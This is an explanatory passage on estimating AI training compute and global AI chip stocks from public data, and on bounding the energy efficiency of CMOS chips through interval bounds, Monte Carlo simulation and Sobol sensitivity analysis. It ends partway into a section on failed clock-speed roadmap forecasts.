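A model's training compute can be estimated from its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the model, and the number of tokens it was trained on, counting repeats. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, or six in total. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing the hardware utilisation.

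For Gemini Ultra, Google named the type of chip, its TPU v4, but not how many it used or for how long. Outsiders therefore have to multiply chips, peak speed, utilisation and time:

1. The Information reportedly counted 77,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis reportedly counted 14 groups of 4,096, or 57,344. Neither count is official, and both could come from the same people at Google.
2. A TPU v4 has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits.
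3. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI, so 40% is a reasonable guess.
4. The running time is unknown. 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, is an assumption.

*57,344 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

Running the smaller cluster for 90 days at 30% utilisation gives 3.7 × 10²⁵, and running the larger one for 180 days at 50% gives 1.6 × 10²⁶. The difference in running time accounts for more of this range than the disputed chip count does.

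Epoch AI lists Gemini Ultra's training compute as 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It reached this estimate by combining hardware details with a third method, based on benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would produce Gemini Ultra's score and takes the median over all benchmarks.

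To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Five of the seven examples were too high. More efficient training methods would cause such overestimates, because a model trained with them scores as if it had used more compute. The test may also understate the method's error, because it could only include models with known compute, and the method is meant for companies that keep theirs secret.

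Compute estimates based on test scores shouldn't be used to study how test scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI tells users of its data to filter them out.

The database has three confidence labels, each standing for a 90% interval:

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | Everything reported, or only utilisation guessed |
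| Likely | a factor of 10 | A further ambiguity, such as an unreported precision |
| Speculative | a factor of 31 | Hardware and running time both guessed |

Epoch AI labels its estimate for Gemini Ultra "Low-precision" in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses a slightly different set of labels from its database. If "Low-precision" corresponds to "Likely", the interval runs from 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would match Grok 4. The labels aren't fully consistent, since GPT-4 is "Low-precision" in the list but is the example of a "Speculative" estimate in the database's documentation.

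Epoch AI's labels describe an estimate's spread and reveal little about its pedigree. It rates its figure for xAI's Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as "High-precision", although the figure relies partly on statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. A company that promotes itself on the size of its computers has an interest in a high estimate. The estimate may still be right, but a forecaster should record that interest next to the narrow range.

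### Models without an estimate

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. The true number could therefore have been as high as 55, even if the search had missed no models. Some of the 33 had no compute figure, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Veo 3 (a video model), all released in 2025. Training compute is especially hard to estimate for reasoning models such as o3, because the extra computation they do while answering raises their test scores without more training.

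In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Epoch AI's capability index. But according to Epoch AI, the largest training run with an estimate is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, so none of the three has a higher estimate. If frontier compute had kept growing 5× a year, someone would have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs have no public estimate, and we can't tell which from the public estimates.

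A gap like this can distort an estimated trend. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year and that figure grows exactly 5× a year, reaching 1.25 × 10²⁷ in the fourth. If that last run is secret and the largest one on record that year used 5 × 10²⁶, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four yearly figures gives growth of only 3.8× a year.

Gaps can also make a trend too steep if developers announce record training runs but not modest ones, or if forecasters estimate missing recent values from test scores while training methods improve. Models just above a fixed threshold become less notable as the frontier advances and often go undocumented, so Epoch AI warns that its projected counts of models are probably too low. Before using a fitted growth rate, a forecaster can refit the line with plausible high and low values for the missing models. If the growth rate hardly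 changes, the gaps don't matter for that forecast.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Epoch AI puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, with over 10 million of them sold in that year alone. The total combines counts made in very different ways:

| Designer | Basis of the count | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue ÷ average price | Price, and the split of revenue among chips |
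| Google | Broadcom's revenue from Google ÷ estimated price | Broadcom's profit margin, and which chips it made when |
| AMD | Estimated AI share of data-centre revenue ÷ price | The AI share, which AMD seldom reports |
| Amazon | A company statement | Whether chips had arrived or were running |
| Huawei | Analysts' counts | Disagreement among analysts |
| Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Separating AI chips from small ones |

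For Nvidia, Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips sold outside China. At $30,000 a chip, that makes 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it makes 5 million. The full model gives 4.3 million, close to Huang's 4 million, but the agreement is not an independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found an error in its code that had made prices too high. Fixing it pushed the chip count above Nvidia's own figure, so the institute raised its price assumptions until the count was almost back where it had been. Using Nvidia's statement this way is sensible, but the same statement can't then also confirm the result. The newer Blackwell chips provide a better test. The model gives 2.54 million up to October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia reported. (Huang's slide actually showed 6 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in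 each chip separately.)

Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, and neither company publishes a price. Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin, which it estimates at 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the low margin and about $2,860 at the high one, so the same spending could buy 43% more chips at the low margin. In January 2026, experts persuaded Epoch AI that Google switches to new TPU generations faster than it had assumed. Epoch AI reports that this change and a revised margin raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

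For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis because its figures are the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Converting Bernstein's counts at the same rates gives about 390,000, below the entire interval. The published range therefore mainly shows how uncertain the number is if SemiAnalysis is right. Epoch AI calls its intervals for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" in the notes to the data.

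Forecasters can also estimate undisclosed figures from suppliers' data. TSMC reports its revenue for each process node, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip components divides this by the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, to estimate the number of wafers. For "3 nm" in the last quarter of 2025, revenue of $8.01 billion at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. A price of $22,000 would give 364,000, and $17,000 would give 471,000. SemiAnalysis's figure was 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of 2025, which looks more like the result of one wrong price than of random error.

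The supply of wafers, memory and packaging limits how many chips companies can make, but it doesn't show how many they made. Epoch AI divides the wafers among designers using chip numbers from its own sales database, so the result can show that a sales figure exceeds what supply allows but can't confirm a figure within that limit. Production and sales can also differ. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* names SemiWiki and TrendForce among the "independent" sources that support its component estimates, but Epoch AI also took its packaging capacities from them. Unless the comparison uses other figures from these sources, it counts the same evidence twice.

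Most 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 either way. Each interval covers one type of chip in one quarter, so the uncertainty of a total depends on whether the errors are shared. In the January 2026 data, Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s over the four quarters of 2024 add up to 2.67 million. If the errors were independent, the 90% interval for the year would be about 2.46 to 2.89 million. But if the assumed price is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in the others. If the errors were fully shared, the interval would be 2.28 to 3.14 million, twice as wide.

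The total also understates the stock by leaving out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, and overstates it by including chips that have worn out. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel exactly.

### Combining two estimates that share a source

Amazon's Trainium2 chip is a useful case because the company eventually gave a number. Before that, outsiders had two ways to estimate how many of these chips Amazon had deployed by the end of 2025.

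One way to estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips is to start from data centres. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and company statements that two large sites held about 1 million. It scaled this up using guesses at the sites' share of the total, which gave 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The other way is to start from production. Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 million chips for 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimated that production that year was four times that of 2024. Adding a quarter to Morgan Stanley's figure to cover 2024 gives about 1.4 million over both years. This second estimate has no published interval, so we can assume that both estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

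On a logarithmic scale, the average of two equally reliable estimates is:

*½ × (log₁₀ 1,900,000 + log₁₀ 1,375,000) = ½ × (6.28 + 6.14) = 6.21, or about 1.6 million chips*

The error of each estimate is log₁₀ 1.5, or 0.176. For two estimates, the error of the average is:

*0.176 × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)*

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If the estimates are equally uncertain, ρ is also the share of each estimate's error variance (its average squared error) that comes from the common source.

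Independence is doubtful because both estimates use SemiAnalysis, one for the growth of production and the other for how much of Amazon's supply went to its main customer, Anthropic. Nobody knows the correlation, so it makes sense to try several values:

| Correlation | Error factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.33 | 1.21 to 2.15 million |
| 0.5 (half the variance shared) | 1.42 | 1.14 to 2.30 million |
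| 1 (fully shared) | 1.50 | 1.08 to 2.42 million |

In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". All three intervals contain that figure, so we can't use it to tell which correlation was right. But a second method was still valuable here, because Epoch AI's original estimate, which relied on the data centres, was 2.5 million. That is 1.8 times Amazon's figure and outside even the widest interval in the table. Epoch AI had written in a note in the data that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million.

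Adding more analysts would help less than it seems. If n equally uncertain estimates have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. When half the variance is shared (ρ = 0.5), five estimates are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

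## Finding which inputs drive the result

A number from a poor source does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in a result comes from each input. An assessor can use this to decide which inputs to examine more closely and which to leave as rough estimates.

Assessors commonly use four methods. Interval bounds set every input to its best or worst value. One-at-a-time variation changes a single input and holds the others fixed. Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for all inputs together, thousands of times, and records the spread of the results. Variance-based sensitivity analysis then attributes a share of that spread to each input.

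*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes enough of its working for a reader to try all four. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) is the technology behind nearly all digital chips, including the H100. The paper estimates the physical limit on how many FLOP a CMOS chip could do per joule, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt because a watt is one joule per second. The estimate is for 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) at about room temperature, and it excludes reversible computing, which would recover energy that today's chips lose as heat.

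### Two energy terms and six inputs

A chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them. The model adds the two:

*energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²)*

The efficiency is one divided by this energy. Capacitance here is the charge each metre of wire takes up per volt. Textbooks give the energy for charging a wire as half the capacitance times the voltage squared. The factor of one half disappears because the chip also discharges the wire, as Ho and colleagues explain in a summary of the paper.

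| Input | Range | Basis of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier studies of reliable switching |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier circuit, without and with overheads |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | Today's value and a tenfold improvement |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the smallest and largest plausible gate pitch |
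| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One wire for each switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Judgement and the IEEE roadmap |

Some of these ranges are better supported than others. The capacitance of on-chip wires has changed little since at least 2007, and the paper describes a tenfold improvement as optimistic. The estimate for the number of switches starts from a circuit of 368 transistors that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The paper rounds this down to 300 and assumes that only a tenth of the transistors switch at a time, which gives 30. The upper end of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control and reliability, and that all of them switch.

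The results on voltage conflict. In theory, a transistor can switch at 0.036 V, but studies of real circuits found that energy use is lowest at around 0.2 V, and according to one analysis, practical chips need at least 0.5 V. The lower end of the range was set at 0.1 V to include the circuit studies' figure and exclude the theoretical one.

The model omits leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. Near the middle of the estimate, leakage would use 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy than switching and wires. At the most optimistic end, it would use a comparable amount, so the model's highest values are somewhat too high.

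### Interval bounds and a printed error

Interval bounds need only multiplication. The transistor term gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J when both of its inputs are at their worst and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ when both are at their best. For the wires, the worst and best cases are:

*2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ × 3,000 × 0.6² ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ J per FLOP, or 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J*

*2 × 10⁻¹¹ × 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ × 30 × 0.1² ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻²⁰ J per FLOP, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J*

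The paper gives 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ instead. The same inputs produce those values if the voltage is not squared, so the upper bound is too low by a factor of ten. That bound also conflicts with the paper's discussion of leakage, which puts the most optimistic case for wires at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.

Comparing the printed lower bound with a real chip would also have raised suspicion. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Under that assumption, the printed lower bound on maximum efficiency is 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J at FP16. The H100 already reaches 1.4 × 10¹², so the maximum can't be as low as the printed bound. The corrected bound, 1.5 × 10¹², is slightly above the H100's efficiency.

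Other errors are harmless. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit, which the paper gives as 4 × 10⁻²¹ J at 300 kelvin. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature. The paper's number is higher because it omits the factor of ln 2 that appears in the paper's own formula. This doesn't affect the result, because the range for energy per switch comes from other studies.

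Ho and colleagues infer the wire length from the H100's power consumption, assuming 1 V, and get 240 nm, or five times the gate pitch. Elsewhere they put the voltage of current chips at roughly 0.7 V, which would double the length to about 490 nm. But they also attribute all 700 watts of the chip's power to its wires, while citing a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for about half. Using half brings the length back to 240 nm, so correcting only one of these assumptions would make the estimate worse.

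With the voltage squared, the two terms together give a ceiling between 2.3 × 10¹³ and 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, which is 1 to 45,000 times the H100's efficiency at FP16. Interval bounds hold if every input range is right, but they don't show which values inside are likely, and the result reaches an extreme only if every input is at its limit at once. If the four wire inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of falling in the most favourable tenth of its range, the chance that all four do is one in 10,000.

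### Varying one input at a time

One-at-a-time variation starts from a central case. For ranges that span factors of ten, the natural centre is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the lowest value times the highest. With all six inputs at their midpoints, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J per FLOP and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, which gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Moving each input across its range changes the result as follows:

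| Input varied | Efficiency at its worst (FLOP/J) | Efficiency at its best (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| Wires charged per FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Switches per FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Supply voltage | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Energy per switch | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Wire length | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Capacitance | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The method does not account for an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. As a result, the right-hand column wrongly suggests that no improvement can double the efficiency.

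Lowering the supply voltage from its midpoint to 0.1 V improves efficiency by a factor of 1.76, and lowering the energy per switch to its minimum improves it by a factor of 1.67. In the model, the two changes together improve efficiency by a factor of 5.9, about twice the 2.9 that multiplying their separate effects would give. Either change alone leaves the other energy term as it was, and that term then accounts for most of the energy use. Reducing the voltage therefore improves efficiency much more in a chip whose transistors already use little energy per switch.

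An assessor can catch such cases with little extra work by also changing the most important inputs in pairs. Six inputs form only 15 pairs, but 50 form 1,225, and groups of three or more can interact too, so random sampling is easier with that many inputs.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Ho and colleagues drew each input from a log-uniform distribution, which makes every equal stretch of the logarithmic scale equally likely. The number of wires is then as likely to lie between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. To draw a value, the computer picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculates:

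*value = lowest × (highest ÷ lowest)ᵘ*

One draw might give 6.0 × 10⁻²⁰ J per switch, 754 switches, 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ F per metre, 49 nm, 119 wires and 0.42 V. The transistors then use 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ J and the wires 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, for an efficiency of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The computer repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution.

The energy-efficiency estimate has a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Dividing the mean by 16 converts it to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

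The geometric mean is half the 9.3 × 10¹⁵ that the midpoints gave. In a typical draw, one of the two terms is much larger than the other and determines the total. A single calculation with midpoint inputs doesn't include such cases, so it overestimates the ceiling.

The error in the printed wire bounds probably didn't affect the simulation. An approximate recalculation, with all inputs independent, gives a geometric mean of about 5 × 10¹⁵ with the voltage squared and 2.4 × 10¹⁵ without. The published value of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ is close to the squared result.

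In their summary, Ho and colleagues say there is room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. That range spans about one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate of 207, so it covers roughly two thirds of the probability. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval runs from about 15 to 3,000. Others have repeated only the central estimate. For example, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) cites a 200-fold improvement, or about two orders of magnitude.

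A simulation can't show how much a number matters if it never varies that number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* criticizes a model for this reason, because its forecasts of hardware prices, algorithms and spending were single numbers. The CMOS paper fixes the divisor that converts FP4 to FP16 at 16. If energy grew in proportion to the number of bits, the right divisor would be 4, and the ceiling would be about 830 times the H100. That difference of 0.6 orders of magnitude is nearly as large as the published standard deviation, but the simulated spread doesn't include it.

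How much the spread matters depends on the question. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's energy consumption, used entirely to run chips at the ceiling, would be enough for about 10³⁵ FLOP at FP16. The low end of the 90% interval is still about 10³⁴ FLOP, or 20 million times the compute used to train Grok 4. An error of a factor of 14 therefore doesn't affect whether the ceiling will stop training runs from growing over the next few years.

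### Dividing the variance among the inputs

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, express how much of a result's variance (the square of its standard deviation) each input is responsible for. If *Y* is the result and *Xᵢ* one of the inputs, the first-order index is:

*Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) ÷ Var(Y)*

E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*] is the average result when *Xᵢ* has a given value and everything else varies. In words, *Sᵢ* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone told us the true value of that input. The total index is:

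*Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] ÷ Var(Y)*

The total index of an input *Xᵢ* is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we learned every input except *Xᵢ*. It includes the input's own effect and all its interactions. For independent inputs, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and a gap between them means the input interacts with others. We can safely fix the value of an input whose total index is near zero.

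For most models a computer has to estimate both indices from thousands of runs, but the wire term is simple enough for a pocket calculator. Written in logarithms, it is a sum:

*log(wire energy) = log(capacitance) + log(length) + log(wires) + 2 × log(voltage)*

When independent quantities are added, their variances add too. A uniform distribution of width *w* has a variance of *w²* ÷ 12, so each input's share of the total variance is its squared width divided by the sum of all four squared widths. The wires span two orders of magnitude, from 30 to 3,000. The voltage spans 0.78 orders of magnitude, which doubles to 1.56 because the formula squares the voltage. The squared widths add up to 8.82, of which the wires contribute 4.

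The last two columns of the table apply the same definitions to the energy in joules, without taking logarithms:

| Input | Width (orders of magnitude) | Share on the log scale | First-order index, in joules | Total index, in joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wires charged per FLOP | 2.00 | 45% | 15% | 64% |
| Supply voltage, squared | 1.56 | 27% | 10% | 53% |
| Wire length | 1.18 | 16% | 6% | 40% |
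| Capacitance | 1.00 | 11% | 5% | 32% |

On the log scale the inputs add without interacting, so each input's first-order index equals its total index. In joules the inputs multiply, and the first-order indices account for 37% of the variance, with interactions accounting for the other 63%. The ranking is the same on both scales, but wire length alone explains 16% of the variance on the log scale and 6% in joules. Both figures are correct for the same model, so a published index needs to be labeled with its scale.

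The wire count should be the first candidate for better research. But even knowing it exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the wire term by only about a quarter, from 0.86 orders of magnitude to 0.63, rather than by 45%.

Without the square, the voltage's share would be 9%, the smallest of the four. Shares calculated this way also depend heavily on the ends of the ranges. Markov puts the limit on supply voltage at around 0.2 V, which simple circuits had already reached. Raising the lower end of the voltage range from 0.1 V to 0.2 V cuts its share to 12%, again the smallest. It also doubles the wire energy at the midpoint and lowers the combined ceiling by a little under a third. A small share can therefore mean that an input doesn't matter, or only that someone gave it a narrow range.

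### From a ceiling to a date

To turn the ceiling into a date, a forecaster needs a second model for how fast chips approach it, and the simplest is a constant doubling time:

*years to the ceiling = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ current efficiency)*

A 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings. According to Ho and colleagues, efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, after doubling every 1.5 years in the decades before. At the 2.7-year rate, efficiency would reach the ceiling 21 years after the H100, in 2043. The standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude equals 2.3 doublings, which shifts the date by about six years either way.

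The doubling time of energy efficiency is uncertain too. In 2023, Epoch AI found that efficiency at FP32 doubled every 2.7 years for GPUs in general and every 3.0 years for AI chips, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.3 years for the latter. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave a doubling time of two years for leading chips, and its *AI energy use* (2026) still used the 40% annual rate. The 2.7-year and two-year estimates probably differ because they cover different sets of chips.

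| Doubling time | Basis | Ceiling reached | Shift from 0.7 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 years | Leading AI chips, 2024 | 2037 | 5 years |
| 2.7 years | GPUs in general, FP32 | 2043 | 6 years |
| 3.0 years | AI chips, FP32 | 2045 | 7 years |
| 3.3 years | Slow end of the 90% interval | 2047 | 8 years |

If the doubling time is uniformly distributed on a log scale between 2.0 and 3.3 years, the ceiling accounts for roughly four fifths of the variance in the waiting time and the doubling time for the rest. This suggests that a better physical estimate of the ceiling would narrow the range of dates more than better trend data would.

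Newer chips put that in doubt. Nvidia lists its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at 2 × 10¹⁵ dense FP8 FLOP/s and up to 700 watts. Blackwell reaches 5 × 10¹⁵ at up to 1,200 watts, so it does about 1.5 times as much FP8 arithmetic per joule as Hopper. Blackwell Ultra has the same FP8 speed as Blackwell but draws up to 1,400 watts, which lowers the ratio to 1.25.

For Rubin, the generation that followed in 2026, Nvidia gives dense speeds of 4 × 10¹⁵ at FP16, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at FP8 and 35 × 10¹⁵ at FP4. The power figure comes from other sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes a rise in the chip's rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, say that these are two settings of the same chip, and that the higher one increases speed proportionally less than power.

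Relative to the H100, Rubin at 2,300 watts does 1.2 times as much arithmetic per joule at FP16 and 2.7 times as much at FP8. At 1,800 watts, the gains would be 1.6 and 3.4 if Rubin kept its full speed, but it runs slower at that setting, so the true gains are somewhat lower. A doubling time of 2.7 years predicts a gain of 2.8 over the four years between the chips. Progress at FP8 is on trend, but progress at FP16 has been far slower, with a doubling time of at least six years. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to Nvidia's choice to double the width of the matrix circuits for FP4 and FP8 only.

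At six years per doubling, efficiency would reach the ceiling around 2068. If the doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from two to six years, it contributes about half of the variance in the waiting time. Two chips from one manufacturer are weak evidence of a trend, and the H100 wasn't the most efficient chip of its day at FP16. Epoch AI's 2024 comparison put Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which is higher than Rubin's efficiency at full power.

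Unlike the H100, Rubin has an FP4 mode, so its FP4 efficiency can be compared directly with the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Rubin reaches 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at 2,300 watts and at most 1.9 × 10¹³ at 1,800 watts, so the ceiling is still 240 to 310 times higher. After four years of progress, this gap is larger than the 207-fold gap that the paper calculated for the H100. Dividing by the fixed conversion factor of 16 made the ceiling look closer than it was, because Rubin is less than nine times as fast at FP4 as at FP16. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years from Rubin's FP4 figure, it will reach the ceiling in about 2048.

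All these dates assume that efficiency improves at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. More likely, the last few doublings will be harder than the first, so efficiency would start to level off earlier and reach the ceiling later, if at all.

### Do log-uniform ranges invent knowledge?

If an expert says only that a chip must charge between 30 and 3,000 wires per operation, using a log-uniform distribution for that range adds the assumption that there is a 50% chance of fewer than 300. An ordinary uniform distribution over the same range puts that chance at 9%. Its geometric mean is about 1,160 wires instead of 300, which makes the typical wire energy nearly four times as high. The expert's range gives no reason to prefer either distribution, so part of the simulated result comes from the choice of distribution.

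Probability boxes avoid this choice by giving the lowest and highest probability of each statement compatible with what the expert said. Suppose the expert adds that 300 is the median. The chance of fewer than 100 wires could then be anything from 0% to 50%, whereas the log-uniform distribution gives 26%. Carrying these bounds through the model produces a box for the result. If only the ends of the ranges are known, the box adds no information to the interval bounds, and every ceiling from 1 to 45,000 times the H100 remains possible.

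The main argument for Monte Carlo simulation is that engineers know more than the ends of their ranges, and an answer that rules out almost nothing is honest but doesn't help anyone plan. Log-uniform sampling is a sensible default for quantities that could be off by a factor of ten, because it doesn't favour large values as uniform sampling does. Ho and colleagues call it only weakly informative, and they aimed for an answer accurate to an order of magnitude.

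If each log range instead has a triangular distribution with its peak in the middle, every standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2 (the wire term's falls from 0.86 to 0.61), but each input's share of the variance stays the same. The ranking of the inputs is therefore better supported than the width of the result. A forecaster whose decision depends on the tails, such as the chance that efficiency will stall within ten years, should also look at the box.

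### Inputs that move together

The variance shares also assume that the inputs are independent, but capacitance and wire length probably aren't. Spacing wires further apart lowers their capacitance, but it also spreads out the chip and makes the wires longer. If the two were perfectly negatively correlated, the standard deviation of the wire term would be 0.73 instead of 0.86. If they were perfectly positively correlated, perhaps because one advance in manufacturing improved both, it would be 0.97. When inputs are correlated, part of the variance comes from them jointly, so the total no longer divides into a separate share for each input.

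Ho and colleagues had no data on these correlations, so they sampled them as well. They used a copula, a method for linking random draws while leaving each input's own distribution unchanged:

1. Draw a correlation between 0 and 1. Their formula gives an average of about 0.38.
2. Draw a set of normally distributed numbers with that correlation, one for each input.
3. Convert each number to a percentile, and take the value at that percentile of the input's range.
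4. With a probability of one half, reverse the direction of the last step, because the sign of the correlation is unknown.

This widened the distribution for the wires. The paper acknowledges that the method is ad hoc but argues that it is better than assuming independence, which would make the estimate overconfident.

Their argument is reasonable, but their description doesn't say whether the computer decides to reverse each input separately or reverses them all together. If it decides separately, positive and negative correlations cancel on average and the variance of the log wire energy doesn't change. If it reverses them all together, every correlation stays positive and the standard deviation rises to about 1.0. The reported widening suggests the second version, which wouldn't represent trade-offs such as the one between capacitance and length. Ho and colleagues published their code,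 so an assessor could check. A better model would make wire spacing a separate input and calculate both capacitance and length from it.

The largest dependence is between the number of switches and the number of wires, and the copula wasn't designed to handle it. The paper derives the number of wires from the number of switches, one wire for each, but lists them as two variables and treats the transistor count as independent of the other inputs. If both are the same unknown number, the simulation should draw it once and use it in both terms. This raises the geometric mean from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J and the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, according to an approximate calculation that leaves out the copula.

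## Constraints and remedies that a model leaves out

Sensitivity analysis can't vary a factor that the model leaves out, so the forecast's uncertainty interval can be narrow and still miss the true value. A forecast of progress is too high if the model omits a constraint, such as a limit on heat, and too low if it omits a remedy, such as a better transistor. The chip industry's published roadmaps contain examples of both errors.

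### Clock speeds above 10 GHz

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps its circuits take per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The industry's shared forecast of clock speed was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which looked 15 years ahead. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), to which 839 experts contributed, projected 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 19.3 GHz for 2013. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition System Drivers Abstract* (2013) put high-performance processors at 5.5 GHz. The 2001 projection for 2013 was 3.5 times the 2013 figure, an error of 0.55 orders of magnitude.

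The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the 2001 figure is for the "local" clock, which drives the fastest circuits on a chip, and later editions changed the metric. But a difference in metric can't explain most of the gap, because the fastest processors on sale around 2013 ran at about 5.5 GHz and ordinary desktop chips at about 4 GHz.

| Edition | Clock speed forecast for 2013 | Growth per year |
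|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.2 GHz (interpolated) | 17% from 1999 to 2014 |
| 2001 | 19.3 GHz | 32% until 2005, then 17% |
| 2007 | 7.5 GHz (calculated from 4.7 GHz in 2007) | 8% |
| 2013 | 5.5 GHz | 4% |

The 1999 figures come from the roadmap's 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, which reprints them beside its own.

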